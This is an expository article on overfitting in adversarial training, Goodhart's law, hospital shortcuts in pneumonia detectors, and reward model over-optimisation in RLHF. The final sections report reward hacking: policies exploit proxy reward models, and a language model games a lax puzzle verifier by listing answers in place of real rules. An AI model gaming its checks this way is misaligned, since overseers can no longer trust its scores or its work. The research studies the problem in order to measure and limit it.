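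In experiments with networks, overfitting also grows with the budget, up to a point. Wei and colleagues found little robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and much more at 8/255. But the drop from best to final accuracy shrank from 5.3 points at 8/255 to 3.2 at 16/255, which the linear example does not predict. They suggest that with a very large budget the network never learns many shared features, so it has fewer to lose.

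### Robust accuracy in 2026

Generated data accounts for much of the progress on CIFAR-10 since 2020. Under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255, an early-stopped network from Rice and colleagues classified 53.4% of test images correctly. Wang and colleagues reached 70.7% in 2023 with 50 million generated images, and Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% in 2024 with 300 million. The best CIFAR-10 model in the catalogue that Bunzel analysed in July 2026 reached 75.3%, and the catalogue has none from after 2024.

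Robust accuracy lags further behind on harder datasets. Adversarially trained models average 32.1% on CIFAR-100 at the same perturbation budget, and 46.7% on ImageNet at half that budget.

To predict how far larger runs could go, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a formula to the loss of networks of different sizes:

loss = A / (parameters)^a + B / (images)^b + E

A, B, a and b are constants estimated from the data, and E is the loss that scaling cannot remove. B and E also depend on the quality of the generated images. The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90% even with a perfect generator. Reaching that level with 2024 methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of that year's leading processors. This is a long extrapolation, since the largest network used to fit the formula had 316 million parameters.

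They also asked people to classify attacked pictures that had fooled their best network, and estimated from the answers that human accuracy would be around 90% too. The study was small, but it suggests that part of the remaining error comes from how the test is scored. If an attack changes a picture of a horse so much that people no longer see a horse, a network that gives the same answer as they do is still marked wrong.

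### Catastrophic overfitting

Because PGD is slow, developers would like to train with FGSM. For years this seemed not to work, and Wong and colleagues found much of the reason. In some of their runs, the network's accuracy against PGD attacks suddenly dropped to zero, a failure they named catastrophic overfitting. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

| Attack during training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
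|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original picture | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.1% | 38.9% | 8 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
| PGD with seven steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 minutes |

Training with a random start and a moderate step size performed nearly as well as PGD training and used less than a fifth of the computation. A step size that was too large caused the collapse again.

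In one of Andriushchenko and Flammarion's runs, the collapse came around epoch 23. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss that PGD found had never exceeded FGSM's by more than 5%. They also tracked gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the loss gradients at a picture and at a random point in the box around it. A value of 1 means that the loss is effectively linear inside the box, which is when FGSM finds the worst change. During the collapse, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch.

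The sine curve from earlier shows how this satisfies the training objective. The loss at the point FGSM jumps to can fall because the network becomes robust, or because its loss curves so that the slope at the picture leads FGSM to a harmless point. The one-step objective does not distinguish between these outcomes, since both give a low training loss.

Wong and colleagues thought that random starts helped by making the training examples more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing every PGD change to a corner of the box, where each pixel has moved by exactly 8/255. This removed the variety, but robust accuracy was 50.6%, against 50.5% for ordinary PGD training. They argue that a random start helps because it shortens the average change, which makes the linear approximation more accurate. For d pixels and a step of α, the average squared length is

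d × (ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/6ε)

With ε = 8/255 and α = 10/255, this is equivalent to changing every pixel by about 7/255. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no randomness did about as well, at 45.4% against 45.6% with early stopping.

A random start therefore only postpones the failure. It raised the largest workable perturbation budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was zero again. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that a random start delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) instead attributes the benefit to recovery from collapse. In its experiments, FGSM without a random start also produced a robust network if a few batches of PGD training followed each collapse.

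Catastrophic overfitting can occur even in small networks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified small random noise. When they set that filter to zero, gradient alignment recovered from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks they could not find individual filters responsible, so they added a general penalty, GradAlign, which grows as alignment falls. GradAlign prevented catastrophic overfitting on CIFAR-10 even with perturbations of 32/255, but made FGSM training about three times slower.

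GradAlign remains a standard point of comparison, and *SORA* (2026) gives settings for both GradAlign and the random start. The cause of catastrophic overfitting is not fully settled. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) argues that existing remedies, including GradAlign, do not adequately explain the mechanism.

### Telling the two failures apart

Preventing catastrophic overfitting does not prevent robust overfitting. When Rice and colleagues reduced the FGSM step to 7/255, the network avoided catastrophic overfitting, but its robust test error under PGD still rose from 53.7% to 59.8% by the end of training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion likewise found that networks trained with GradAlign lost a little robustness after 30 epochs. More training images address robust overfitting, which comes from fitting a finite sample too closely, but they should not by themselves stop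 catastrophic overfitting, because the one-step attack is just as weak on new images.

Wei and colleagues infer a common mechanism because their measure of shared features also collapsed to 2.1 after catastrophic overfitting. But if the measure falls both when the sample is too small and when the attack is too weak, the loss of shared features may be a symptom of lost robustness, at least in the second case.

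Running PGD on a single batch of training images is enough to reveal catastrophic overfitting, and Wong and colleagues used this check to stop their runs in time. Detecting robust overfitting requires attacking held-out images, because the network keeps improving on the training set against every attack it trains on.

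## Overfitting and Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once policymakers use them for control. He was responding to monetary measures that had broken down after central banks adopted them as targets. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later generalised Goodhart's law to say that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) points out that training a model makes a measure the target, because training means optimising a loss. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes overfitting as a special case of the law, in which the proxy is the score on a finite set of samples.

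### A goal that stalls and a goal that gets worse

Sohl-Dickstein (2022), in *Too much efficiency makes everything worse*, compares overfitting to Goodhart's law. In his account, optimising a proxy improves the goal only until training has used up what the two have in common. If training continues, the goal often gets worse, sometimes much worse than with no optimisation at all. He calls this decline the strong version of Goodhart's law, and expects it outside machine learning too, for example in schools that drill pupils for standardised tests and neglect the skills the tests are meant to measure.

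He separates the strong version from overfitting, which he takes to mean only that the proxy has become better than the goal. He also argues that the optimizer's curse, the disappointment that follows from choosing the highest estimate, explains why the gap between proxy and goal widens but not why the goal gets worse. With the coin-tossing classifiers, the gap widens without the goal getting worse.

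The argument holds when every candidate's error comes from the same normal distribution, whatever the candidate's quality. A higher score then always means higher expected quality. The argument does not hold for all errors. In Arbital's example of ten options, the bad options had much noisier estimates, and choosing the highest estimate did worse than choosing at random.

Sohl-Dickstein attributes worsening performance on the goal to a close match between the model's flexibility and the difficulty of the proxy task, as at the peak of double descent. He says this understanding is incomplete. It does not cover a classifier whose scores keep growing, because its test loss rises without such a match.

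He also suggests applying remedies for overfitting to institutions. Unannounced quizzes would act like noise in training, and a news blackout before an election would act like early stopping. Making a network larger also works well against overfitting, but he calls the institutional equivalent, blindly making institutions better at pursuing misaligned goals, "a terrible idea". A large network can fit every training label and still predict well, but there is no similar assurance that a school with perfect test scores has taught its pupils anything beyond the test.

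### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation can break the link between a proxy and a goal. Each has a counterpart in supervised learning, some closer than others.

Overfitting to a sample corresponds to the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, in which selecting for the proxy also selects for noise. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable for any inexact measure. Pulling estimates towards a prior corrects the predictable overestimate of the chosen option's value, and it can sometimes lead to a better choice. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives an example in which true values have a variance of 1 and estimates are always off by 10, up or down with equal probability. An option estimated at −8 must be worth about 2, while one estimated at 10.5 is worth about 0.5, so the option with the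 lower estimate is better. In machine learning, however, the Bayesian calculation often requires too much computation, and the prior may not match the world.

In the extremal variant, optimisation leads to unusual cases where the old relationship no longer holds. Suppose a crop's yield is 10x − x² for x units of fertiliser, and a model has seen only doses between 0 and 2. The best straight line over that range is 8x + 0.67, and its error there is at most 0.67. A farmer who seeks the highest predicted yield will go far beyond that range. At 10 units the line predicts a yield of about 81, but the true yield is zero. Manheim and Garrabrant attribute many such failures in machine learning to underfitting, where the model is too simple, so this variant is close to the opposite of overfitting.

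In the causal variant, someone intervenes on something that correlates with the goal but does not cause it, so the intervention does not achieve the goal. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of carrying an umbrella to make it rain. The usual counterpart in supervised learning is a model that relies on a correlate of the label instead of its cause, but the match is loose because a model that only makes predictions does not intervene. Under Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions, a correlation that disappears in a new setting is closer to the extremal variant. The causal variant would apply if a hospital bought new scanners because a model predicted lower risk for patients scanned on them.

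The adversarial variant requires another agent with different aims, such as a spammer who rewrites messages to pass a filter or an attacker who constructs adversarial examples. Manheim and Garrabrant include cases where the regulator creates the incentive, as in the perhaps legendary story of a bounty on cobras that led people to breed them.

*Embedded Agency* suggests that these failures tend to appear in order as optimisation increases, with regressional first and adversarial last. Developers who have dealt with selected noise may therefore still face other forms of Goodhart's law.

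### A pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals

Relying on a convenient correlate is called shortcut learning. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues documented a case in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), using 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems. They trained a network on scans from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. They then tested it on held-out scans from both and on scans from the third system, in Indiana.

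They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random scan with pneumonia than to a random scan without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Test scans | What ranks the scans | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | The network | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | The hospital alone | 0.861 |
| Mount Sinai only | The network | 0.805 |
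| NIH only | The network | 0.733 |
| Indiana | The network | 0.815 |

The second row does not use the images. About nine in ten of the pneumonia scans came from Mount Sinai and about eight in ten of the scans without pneumonia came from NIH, so putting every Mount Sinai scan first gives a good ranking. A network trained to identify the hospital from the image was right more than 99.9% of the time on scans from both hospitals, so the pneumonia network could have used this shortcut.

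When all the test scans come from one hospital, knowing the hospital does not help to rank them, and the AUC falls to between 0.73 and 0.82. This is true at the two training hospitals as well as in Indiana. The Indiana figure is imprecise (95% interval 0.745 to 0.885) because only 39 scans there showed pneumonia.

To test the explanation, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how pneumonia was divided between the two hospitals. With equal rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as on held-out scans from the two hospitals. When pneumonia was roughly ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the held-out score rose but the score in Indiana did not. The researchers could not fully determine which other differences between hospitals contributed.

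This network had not overfitted in either of the usual senses, since it did well on held-out scans and the team had used early stopping. But the validation scans came from the same two hospitals, where the shortcut worked.

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) describes models that still pick up markers of the hospital instead of signs of disease. A 2025 review, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, found lower performance on outside data in all six studies it covered, but the size of the drop varied a great deal. In one study, accuracy fell from 92.3% to 91.1%. In another, the share of healthy patients correctly cleared fell from 94% to 70%, although the new patients were also older.

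### Useless or harmful: the tail of the error

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, ask when further optimisation stops helping and when it does damage. Their model has one equation:

measure = goal + error

Optimising here means keeping only the candidates with the highest measure, such as the top 1%. Goodhart's law is called weak if the measure and the goal become uncorrelated among the remaining candidates, so selecting harder is useless. It is called strong if the correlation becomes negative, so selecting harder is harmful. The outcome depends on the tail of the error, or how quickly large errors become rare.

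An invented example shows why. Half the candidates have a goal value of 1 and half have 0, and each candidate's measure is its goal value plus an independent error. The table gives the average goal value among candidates whose measure reaches a threshold. The normal errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the exponential ones a mean of 1. The power-law errors are always at least 1, and the probability of an error above x is 1/x^2.5.

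| Threshold | Normal errors | Exponential errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 10 | above 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| 100 | above 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.51 |

To reach a threshold of 10, a good candidate needs an error of at least 9 and a bad one needs an error of at least 10. With normal errors, the good candidate is about 15,000 times as likely to reach it, so nearly all the candidates that do are good. With exponential errors, the good candidate is 2.7 times as likely to reach the threshold, however high it is. With power-law errors, it is only 1.3 times as likely, and this advantage shrinks as the threshold rises. Extreme errors are then common enough that a candidate's quality hardly affects whether it reaches the threshold.

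El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove results of this kind for several distributions. When the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1, its average among the survivors levels off as selection tightens if the errors are exponential. If the errors follow a power law, that average rises and then falls back to its value without selection. If the goal and the error are both normal, the correlation between the goal and the measure among the survivors approaches zero extremely slowly. The outcome depends on how heavy the error's tail is relative to the goal's. When both tails follow power laws and the goal's is heavier, the measure remains excellent however strong the selection.

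When errors are independent of the goal, candidates that pass a threshold are on average at least as good as candidates picked at random, because a higher goal value always makes the threshold easier to reach. Sohl-Dickstein's strong version of Goodhart's law, in which optimisation leaves the goal worse than no optimisation would, therefore requires errors that depend on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct such a case, where the worst candidates have the heaviest-tailed errors and the average goal value falls without limit.

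### A rule of thumb for selection

They also derive a rough limit on how selective to be. If ρ is the correlation between the measure and the goal over all candidates, selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive. For a correlation of 0.9, they put the limit at about the top 49% (the formula gives 48.4%). For 0.99, the limit is about the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

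These figures depend on strong assumptions. The error must be independent of the goal and have a heavy enough tail, and the formula drops constant factors. With normal errors, a correlation of 0.9 would support selecting roughly the top 12%, and a correlation of 0.99 would support selecting about one candidate in 50 billion. Even with stricter selection, the average goal value would keep rising. In one of their simulations with power-law tails for both goal and error, harm appeared only when selection reached about one candidate in four million.

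The model is also hard to apply to overfitting. If the goal is a low true loss and the measure is a low training loss, the error is the generalisation gap. Error rates lie between 0 and 1, so the gap between two of them cannot have a power-law tail, although a gap in cross-entropy might. Independence fails most clearly for models that fit every training example. Their training loss is zero, so the gap equals the true loss, and a larger error always means a worse model.

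El-Mhamdi and Hoang say they do not know how best to use their analysis to predict overfitting, partly because it is unclear what distribution of candidate models training produces. For log-normal errors, their numerical results showed the goal rising, falling and rising again, as in double descent. They have not proved this and doubt that the computation is reliable.

### Errors that depend on the goal

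Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. Suppose first that the goal and the error are jointly normal with average zero, with variances a and b and covariance c. Among candidates whose measure exceeds a high threshold m,

average goal ≈ m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

If the goal varies more than the error, a + c is always positive and the goal keeps rising with m. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign, even though the correlation between measure and goal among the selected cases approaches zero and the measure becomes less informative. The formula turns negative only if c is below −a, which means the measure was negatively correlated with the goal before selection.

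Their second case has an exponentially distributed goal and a heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest when the goal is lowest. Selecting for a high measure then mostly picks candidates with huge errors and almost no value. If the errors start at 1 and the probability of an error above x is 1/x^k, the average goal among candidates that pass a threshold m is approximately 1/m^k. For a threshold of 10, that is about 0.01 when k = 2 and about 0.001 when k = 3, compared with 1 for candidates chosen at random. The lighter tail therefore does more harm here. The harm depends on which candidates have the large errors as well as on how heavy the tail is.

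### The argument for limiting optimisation

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, use these results to argue for a principled limit on optimising general-purpose AI systems. They distinguish two gaps. The first is between the trained model and the best possible model for the stated objective, and includes estimation error from having a finite sample. The second is between the stated objective and what the developers want, and would remain even if training were perfect.

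They reason that nobody can measure the tail of the error or predict where optimisation turns harmful, because nobody can write down the full goal as a formula. They consider the strong form of Goodhart's law a plausible default and expect it to lead to a loss of human control as systems become more autonomous. Developers could limit optimisation by stopping early enough to leave a safety margin, or by restricting the model's size.

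The claim about the default is the weakest step, because the theorems cover particular distributions and not knowing a tail is no evidence that it is heavy. Experience with overfitting also only partly supports the proposal. Held-out data can usually show where the true loss starts to rise, and with double descent, stopping at the first sign of harm can leave a worse model than further training would. But these findings concern estimation error, and when the objective itself is wrongly chosen, held-out data from the same source does not show where optimisation starts to do harm.

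*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a related result about agents that maximise a proxy reward. Unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward, a sufficiently capable agent does catastrophic harm. If the agent's capabilities are sufficiently limited, however, some proxy will improve on present performance. The theorem establishes that such a proxy exists, but does not show how to find it or how to set the right limit.

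*Embedded Agency* describes a more concrete way to limit optimisation, called quantilization. A quantilizer ranks a trusted set of options by proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction f, instead of taking the highest-scoring option. If the average error over the whole set is at most c, the expected overestimate is at most c/f, whatever the tail of the error distribution and however the errors depend on the goal. With an average error of 0.02, choosing from the top 10% limits the expected overestimate to 0.2, and choosing from the top 1% limits it to 2. The guarantee depends on an accurate estimate of c and a good choice of trusted options.

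### Where the comparison breaks down

Overfitting can reasonably be called a case of the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. But overfitting and Goodhart's law are not the same thing, because the law also covers wrongly chosen objectives, which respond differently to the usual tests and remedies for overfitting.

A hypothetical classifier illustrates both problems. It predicts a disease, labelled +1 or −1, from 1,002 measurements on each scan. One measurement is a real sign of the disease, equal to the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. Another is a mark left by the scanner. At the training hospitals, this mark equals twice the label plus noise of the same size, and elsewhere it is only noise. The other 1,000 measurements are noise everywhere. Training sets each weight to the average of label × measurement over the training scans.

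| Training examples | Training error | Held-out error, same hospitals | Error at a new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.005% | 9.8% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 2.1% | 34% |
| 10,000 | 1.2% | 1.3% | 33% |
| Unlimited | 1.3% | 1.3% | 33% |

The gap between the first two error columns is sampling error. It is large with 100 examples, shows up on held-out scans and disappears as the sample grows. The error at the new hospital barely improves, because the scanner's mark also predicts the label in the extra scans. A classifier that used the real sign alone would misclassify 16% of scans everywhere. Developers who compared the two classifiers on held-out scans would reject it in every row, although it is far more accurate at the new hospital.

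Other remedies for overfitting can fail in the same way. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks that lost half their predictive performance at new hospitals. Simpler models lost just as much, so reducing flexibility did not help. DeGrave et al. also warn that a test at another hospital can miss a shortcut that works there too. Their networks relied partly on how patients were positioned, which differed between infected and uninfected patients in both datasets.

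The boundary between the two problems depends on which population the builders have in mind. If the model is meant to work at every hospital, two training hospitals are a sample of two, however many scans each provides. Scans from a hundred hospitals might break the link between the scanner's mark and the disease. In that sense the shortcut is also a sampling error, but more scans from the same two hospitals cannot reduce it. Adding hospitals does not help when the labels themselves record the wrong thing, since every new hospital would repeat the mistake.

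A deeper difference between overfitting and Goodhart's law appears when opponents can adapt to the model. Overfitting does not change the new data, since new handwritten digits look the same whichever classifier was trained on the old ones. In Goodhart's original case, the regularity itself broke down after policymakers began to rely on it. Spam filtering has the same problem, because spammers observe which messages are blocked and change theirs. Retraining on the new messages helps only until the spammers adapt again.

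Users can change in response to an algorithm without any hostile intent. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a recommendation algorithm whose users gradually come to prefer whatever it has already shown them. The designers' measure underestimates this effect but has a correlation of 0.8 with true user satisfaction. Of 100,000 candidate algorithms, the one that scored highest on the designers' measure had a true satisfaction score of 986, while the highest true satisfaction score was 56,539. More past data would not have corrected the choice, because it would describe users before the chosen algorithm had changed them.

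## Optimising against a learned reward model

Sometimes the proxy is a trained model. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, so developers of language models collect human judgements. People read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and a reward model learns to predict their choices by supervised learning. It gives each answer a score r, and predicts that people will prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))). Developers then optimise a second system, the policy, to write answers with high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

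The reward model can overfit the comparisons it is trained on, as any classifier can. The second stage then searches for answers that score highly, and it tends to find ones that the reward model overrates, much as an attacker finds images that a classifier gets wrong.

Suppose a reward model ranks answers perfectly, except that it gives its highest scores to one kind of worthless answer. The starting policy writes such an answer once in 10,000 times. A test on 10,000 held-out comparisons would include about two such answers, so the reward model's accuracy would be about 99.98%. If the policy instead writes n answers and the highest-scoring one is kept (best-of-n selection), the chosen answer is worthless about 0.1% of the time with n = 10, 10% with n = 1,000 and 63% with n = 10,000.

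### A model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge every stage of optimisation would have cost too much, so a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters took their place. The experiment had four steps:

1. A policy wrote pairs of answers to a broad range of instructions.
2. The gold model scored both answers in 100,000 pairs, and the higher-scoring answer counted as the preferred one.
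3. The team trained proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for validation.
4. They optimised a policy against each proxy, by best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. One prompt was a riddle asking what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 answers, according to a small proxy, was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 had a gold score of 0.55. Single prompts do not follow the smooth curve that appears in the average over many prompts.

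### Where the curves peak

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. This is the logarithm of how many times more likely an answer has become, averaged over the answers that the optimised policy writes. A limit on KL resembles an attacker's perturbation budget, but it restricts the probabilities of answers, not their contents.

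For best-of-n selection the KL divergence has a formula. Rank all possible answers by proxy score on a scale u from 0 to 1. The best of n answers has density n × u^(n−1) on this scale, where a single answer has density 1. The average logarithm of u for the best of n is −1/n, so

KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. With the starting policy's average score set to zero, these curves fitted the gold scores well:

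- best-of-n selection: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and between reward models. Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak. For best-of-n selection, α − 2βd = 0, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, α − β ln d − β = 0, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1) and its height is β × e^(α/β − 1).

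The table uses invented coefficients: α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n selection, and α = 0.6 and β = 0.2 for reinforcement learning.

| d | KL | n needed | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 1.20 | 0.92 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 1.20 | 1.14 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0.80 | 1.29 |
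| 7.4 | 55 | out of reach | – | 1.48 |
| 10 | 100 | out of reach | – | 1.39 |

Best-of-n selection peaks at n = 1,400, and choosing from 22,000 answers would take more computation and give a slightly worse result. The best-of-n formula, chosen using data up to n = 1,000, correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails close to the starting policy.

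In the real experiments, too, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n selection to reach the same gold score. KL is a poor way to compare the two methods because a policy can change its wording in ways that affect neither score, which adds KL without any optimisation. Plotting gold scores against proxy scores made the two methods look more alike, although reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold score.

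### Larger reward models, more data and a KL penalty

Larger reward models gave higher and later peaks. For reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with the reward model's size, while β fell steadily. Small changes in β have a large effect on the peak. In the example, lowering β from 0.20 to 0.15 doubles the peak from 1.48 to 3.01.

More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a validation loss of 0.693. Training repeatedly on the same comparisons made little difference. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.684, compared with 0.686 for one pass over 2,000 and 0.655 for one pass over 8,000.

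Policy size mattered less than the team expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it performed better to begin with, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL.

Developers often subtract a penalty proportional to KL from the reward. In this experiment the penalty worked like early stopping, making the policy settle at a smaller KL. At any given KL, it raised the proxy score without improving the gold score, so the gap between them widened. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

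They also used the fitted curve to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons during optimisation. If k rounds each cover a distance d/k and the coefficients stay the same, the total gold score is

k × (d/k) × (α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d) + βd ln k

In the example, a second round would raise the score at d = 7.4 from 1.48 to about 2.5. Each further round adds less, because ln k grows more slowly as k increases. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise reports that retraining on updated feedback slows over-optimisation, with diminishing gains. It adds that direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, degrades similarly at high KL.

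Independent normal noise in the proxy would only slow the gold score's rise, so Gao and his co-authors attribute most of the β term, which makes the score fall, to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, then keep rewarding length after it no longer improves the answers.

### What the gold model leaves out

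The gold model is a learned proxy for human judgement. The experiment measures how far the small reward models depart from the large one, but not how far the large one departs from human judgement, or how far human judgements depart from what people want. People may choose an answer that only looks right, and the team cites a robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball. The gold and proxy models also shared a design, so they may share errors that two unrelated judges would not.

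Later experiments with newer models mostly keep this weakness. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They wanted to know how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. Their theory treats every answer as having its own independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ. M comparisons mention at most 2M answers and reveal nothing about the others, so no policy can expect to do better than the best of those 2M. Combined with a separate limit from the KL divergence K, this gives

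gain ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

where p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The useful amount of KL therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the peak gain were simply proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%.

The measured peaks fitted a straight line in √(ln M) very well, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy. A line in ln M fitted almost as well (0.990), so the experiment is stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula. Growth in proportion to √M fitted much worse (0.803). The pattern held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. The experiments selected from fixed pools of answers and did not train a policy.

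Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies to write stories. Their reward models were language models that compared two stories and chose the better one, some after generating written reasoning and others immediately. A gold judge with 32 billion parameters, trained on Reddit votes, supplied the labels and the final ratings.

At every judge size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of stories. But the judges that answered immediately trained better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons, though their advantage in peak rating was statistically clear in only five. One reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version of itself with 82.3% accuracy. Accuracy on a fixed set does not measure how a judge behaves on the stories that optimisation produces. Larger judges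 generally helped, even when larger than the policy.

The two kinds of judge were trained differently, so the comparison does not show that reasoning itself did harm. The gold ratings may also be misleading. In one setting, 94% of the top-rated policy's stories opened with the same line. When a different large model compared stories from the two kinds of policy, it preferred those from the answer-at-once side in only 42 of 80 cases.

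### A proxy reward with no sampling error

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, found the same rise and fall without estimating anything from a finite sample. They simulated agents in small worlds, such as grids with up to 14 squares on each side, and gave them the exact rules of the world and the exact proxy reward, which differed from the true reward. In 19.3% of the experiments, optimising the proxy more strongly first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

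They explain this geometrically, describing each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting less. These numbers are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a solid shape with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in the same space, and a policy's expected reward depends only on how far its point lies in that direction. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90° apart, moving straight in the proxy's direction raises both. Once the policy reaches a face of the shape, it can only keep raising the proxy by moving along that face, which may lower the true reward.

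In an invented two-dimensional example, the possible policies fill a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 6). The true reward is x and the proxy is x + y, so their gradients are 45° apart.

| Point | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start, (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Reaches the sloping side, (2, 2) | 4 | 2 |
| Highest proxy reward, (0, 6) | 6 | 0 |

More training data would not change this path, because the proxy contains no estimation error.

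Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule for developers who know that the angle between the proxy and true rewards is at most θ. The rule is to stop when the proxy reward gained per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector. In the example, that threshold is 0.71 × 1.41 = 1. The first leg gains 1.41 per unit and the second gains 0.45, so developers following the rule would stop at (2, 2), where the true reward is highest along the path.

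The rule prevented a fall in every experiment, but it is cautious. If the true reward had been y, which is also 45° from the proxy, stopping at (2, 2) would have given up a rise from 2 to 6. In the experiments, stopping lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the world. Developers also need a reliable limit on the angle, and the guarantee no longer holds if that limit is too small.

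### Automatically checked answers

Much current training replaces the reward model with a program that checks answers, for example by running tests on code. A program does not overfit a set of comparisons, but it may still accept wrong answers. When a policy exploits such errors, researchers call it reward hacking.

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes some trains and says which go east, and the model has to find the rule, such as "trains with a red car go east". The checker used in training tested only whether the answer gave every train the right direction, so a list of the eastbound trains also passed. A stricter check renamed the trains before testing, so that only a real rule would pass. Scores on the two checks rose together until about step 250. Then the score on the original check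 kept rising while the score on the stricter one levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. A second model, trained on the stricter check, never developed a gap.

Longer training seems to make such shortcuts more common. The 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 used none in 1,000 puzzles, while Olmo 3.1, which was trained the same way for longer, used them in 13.

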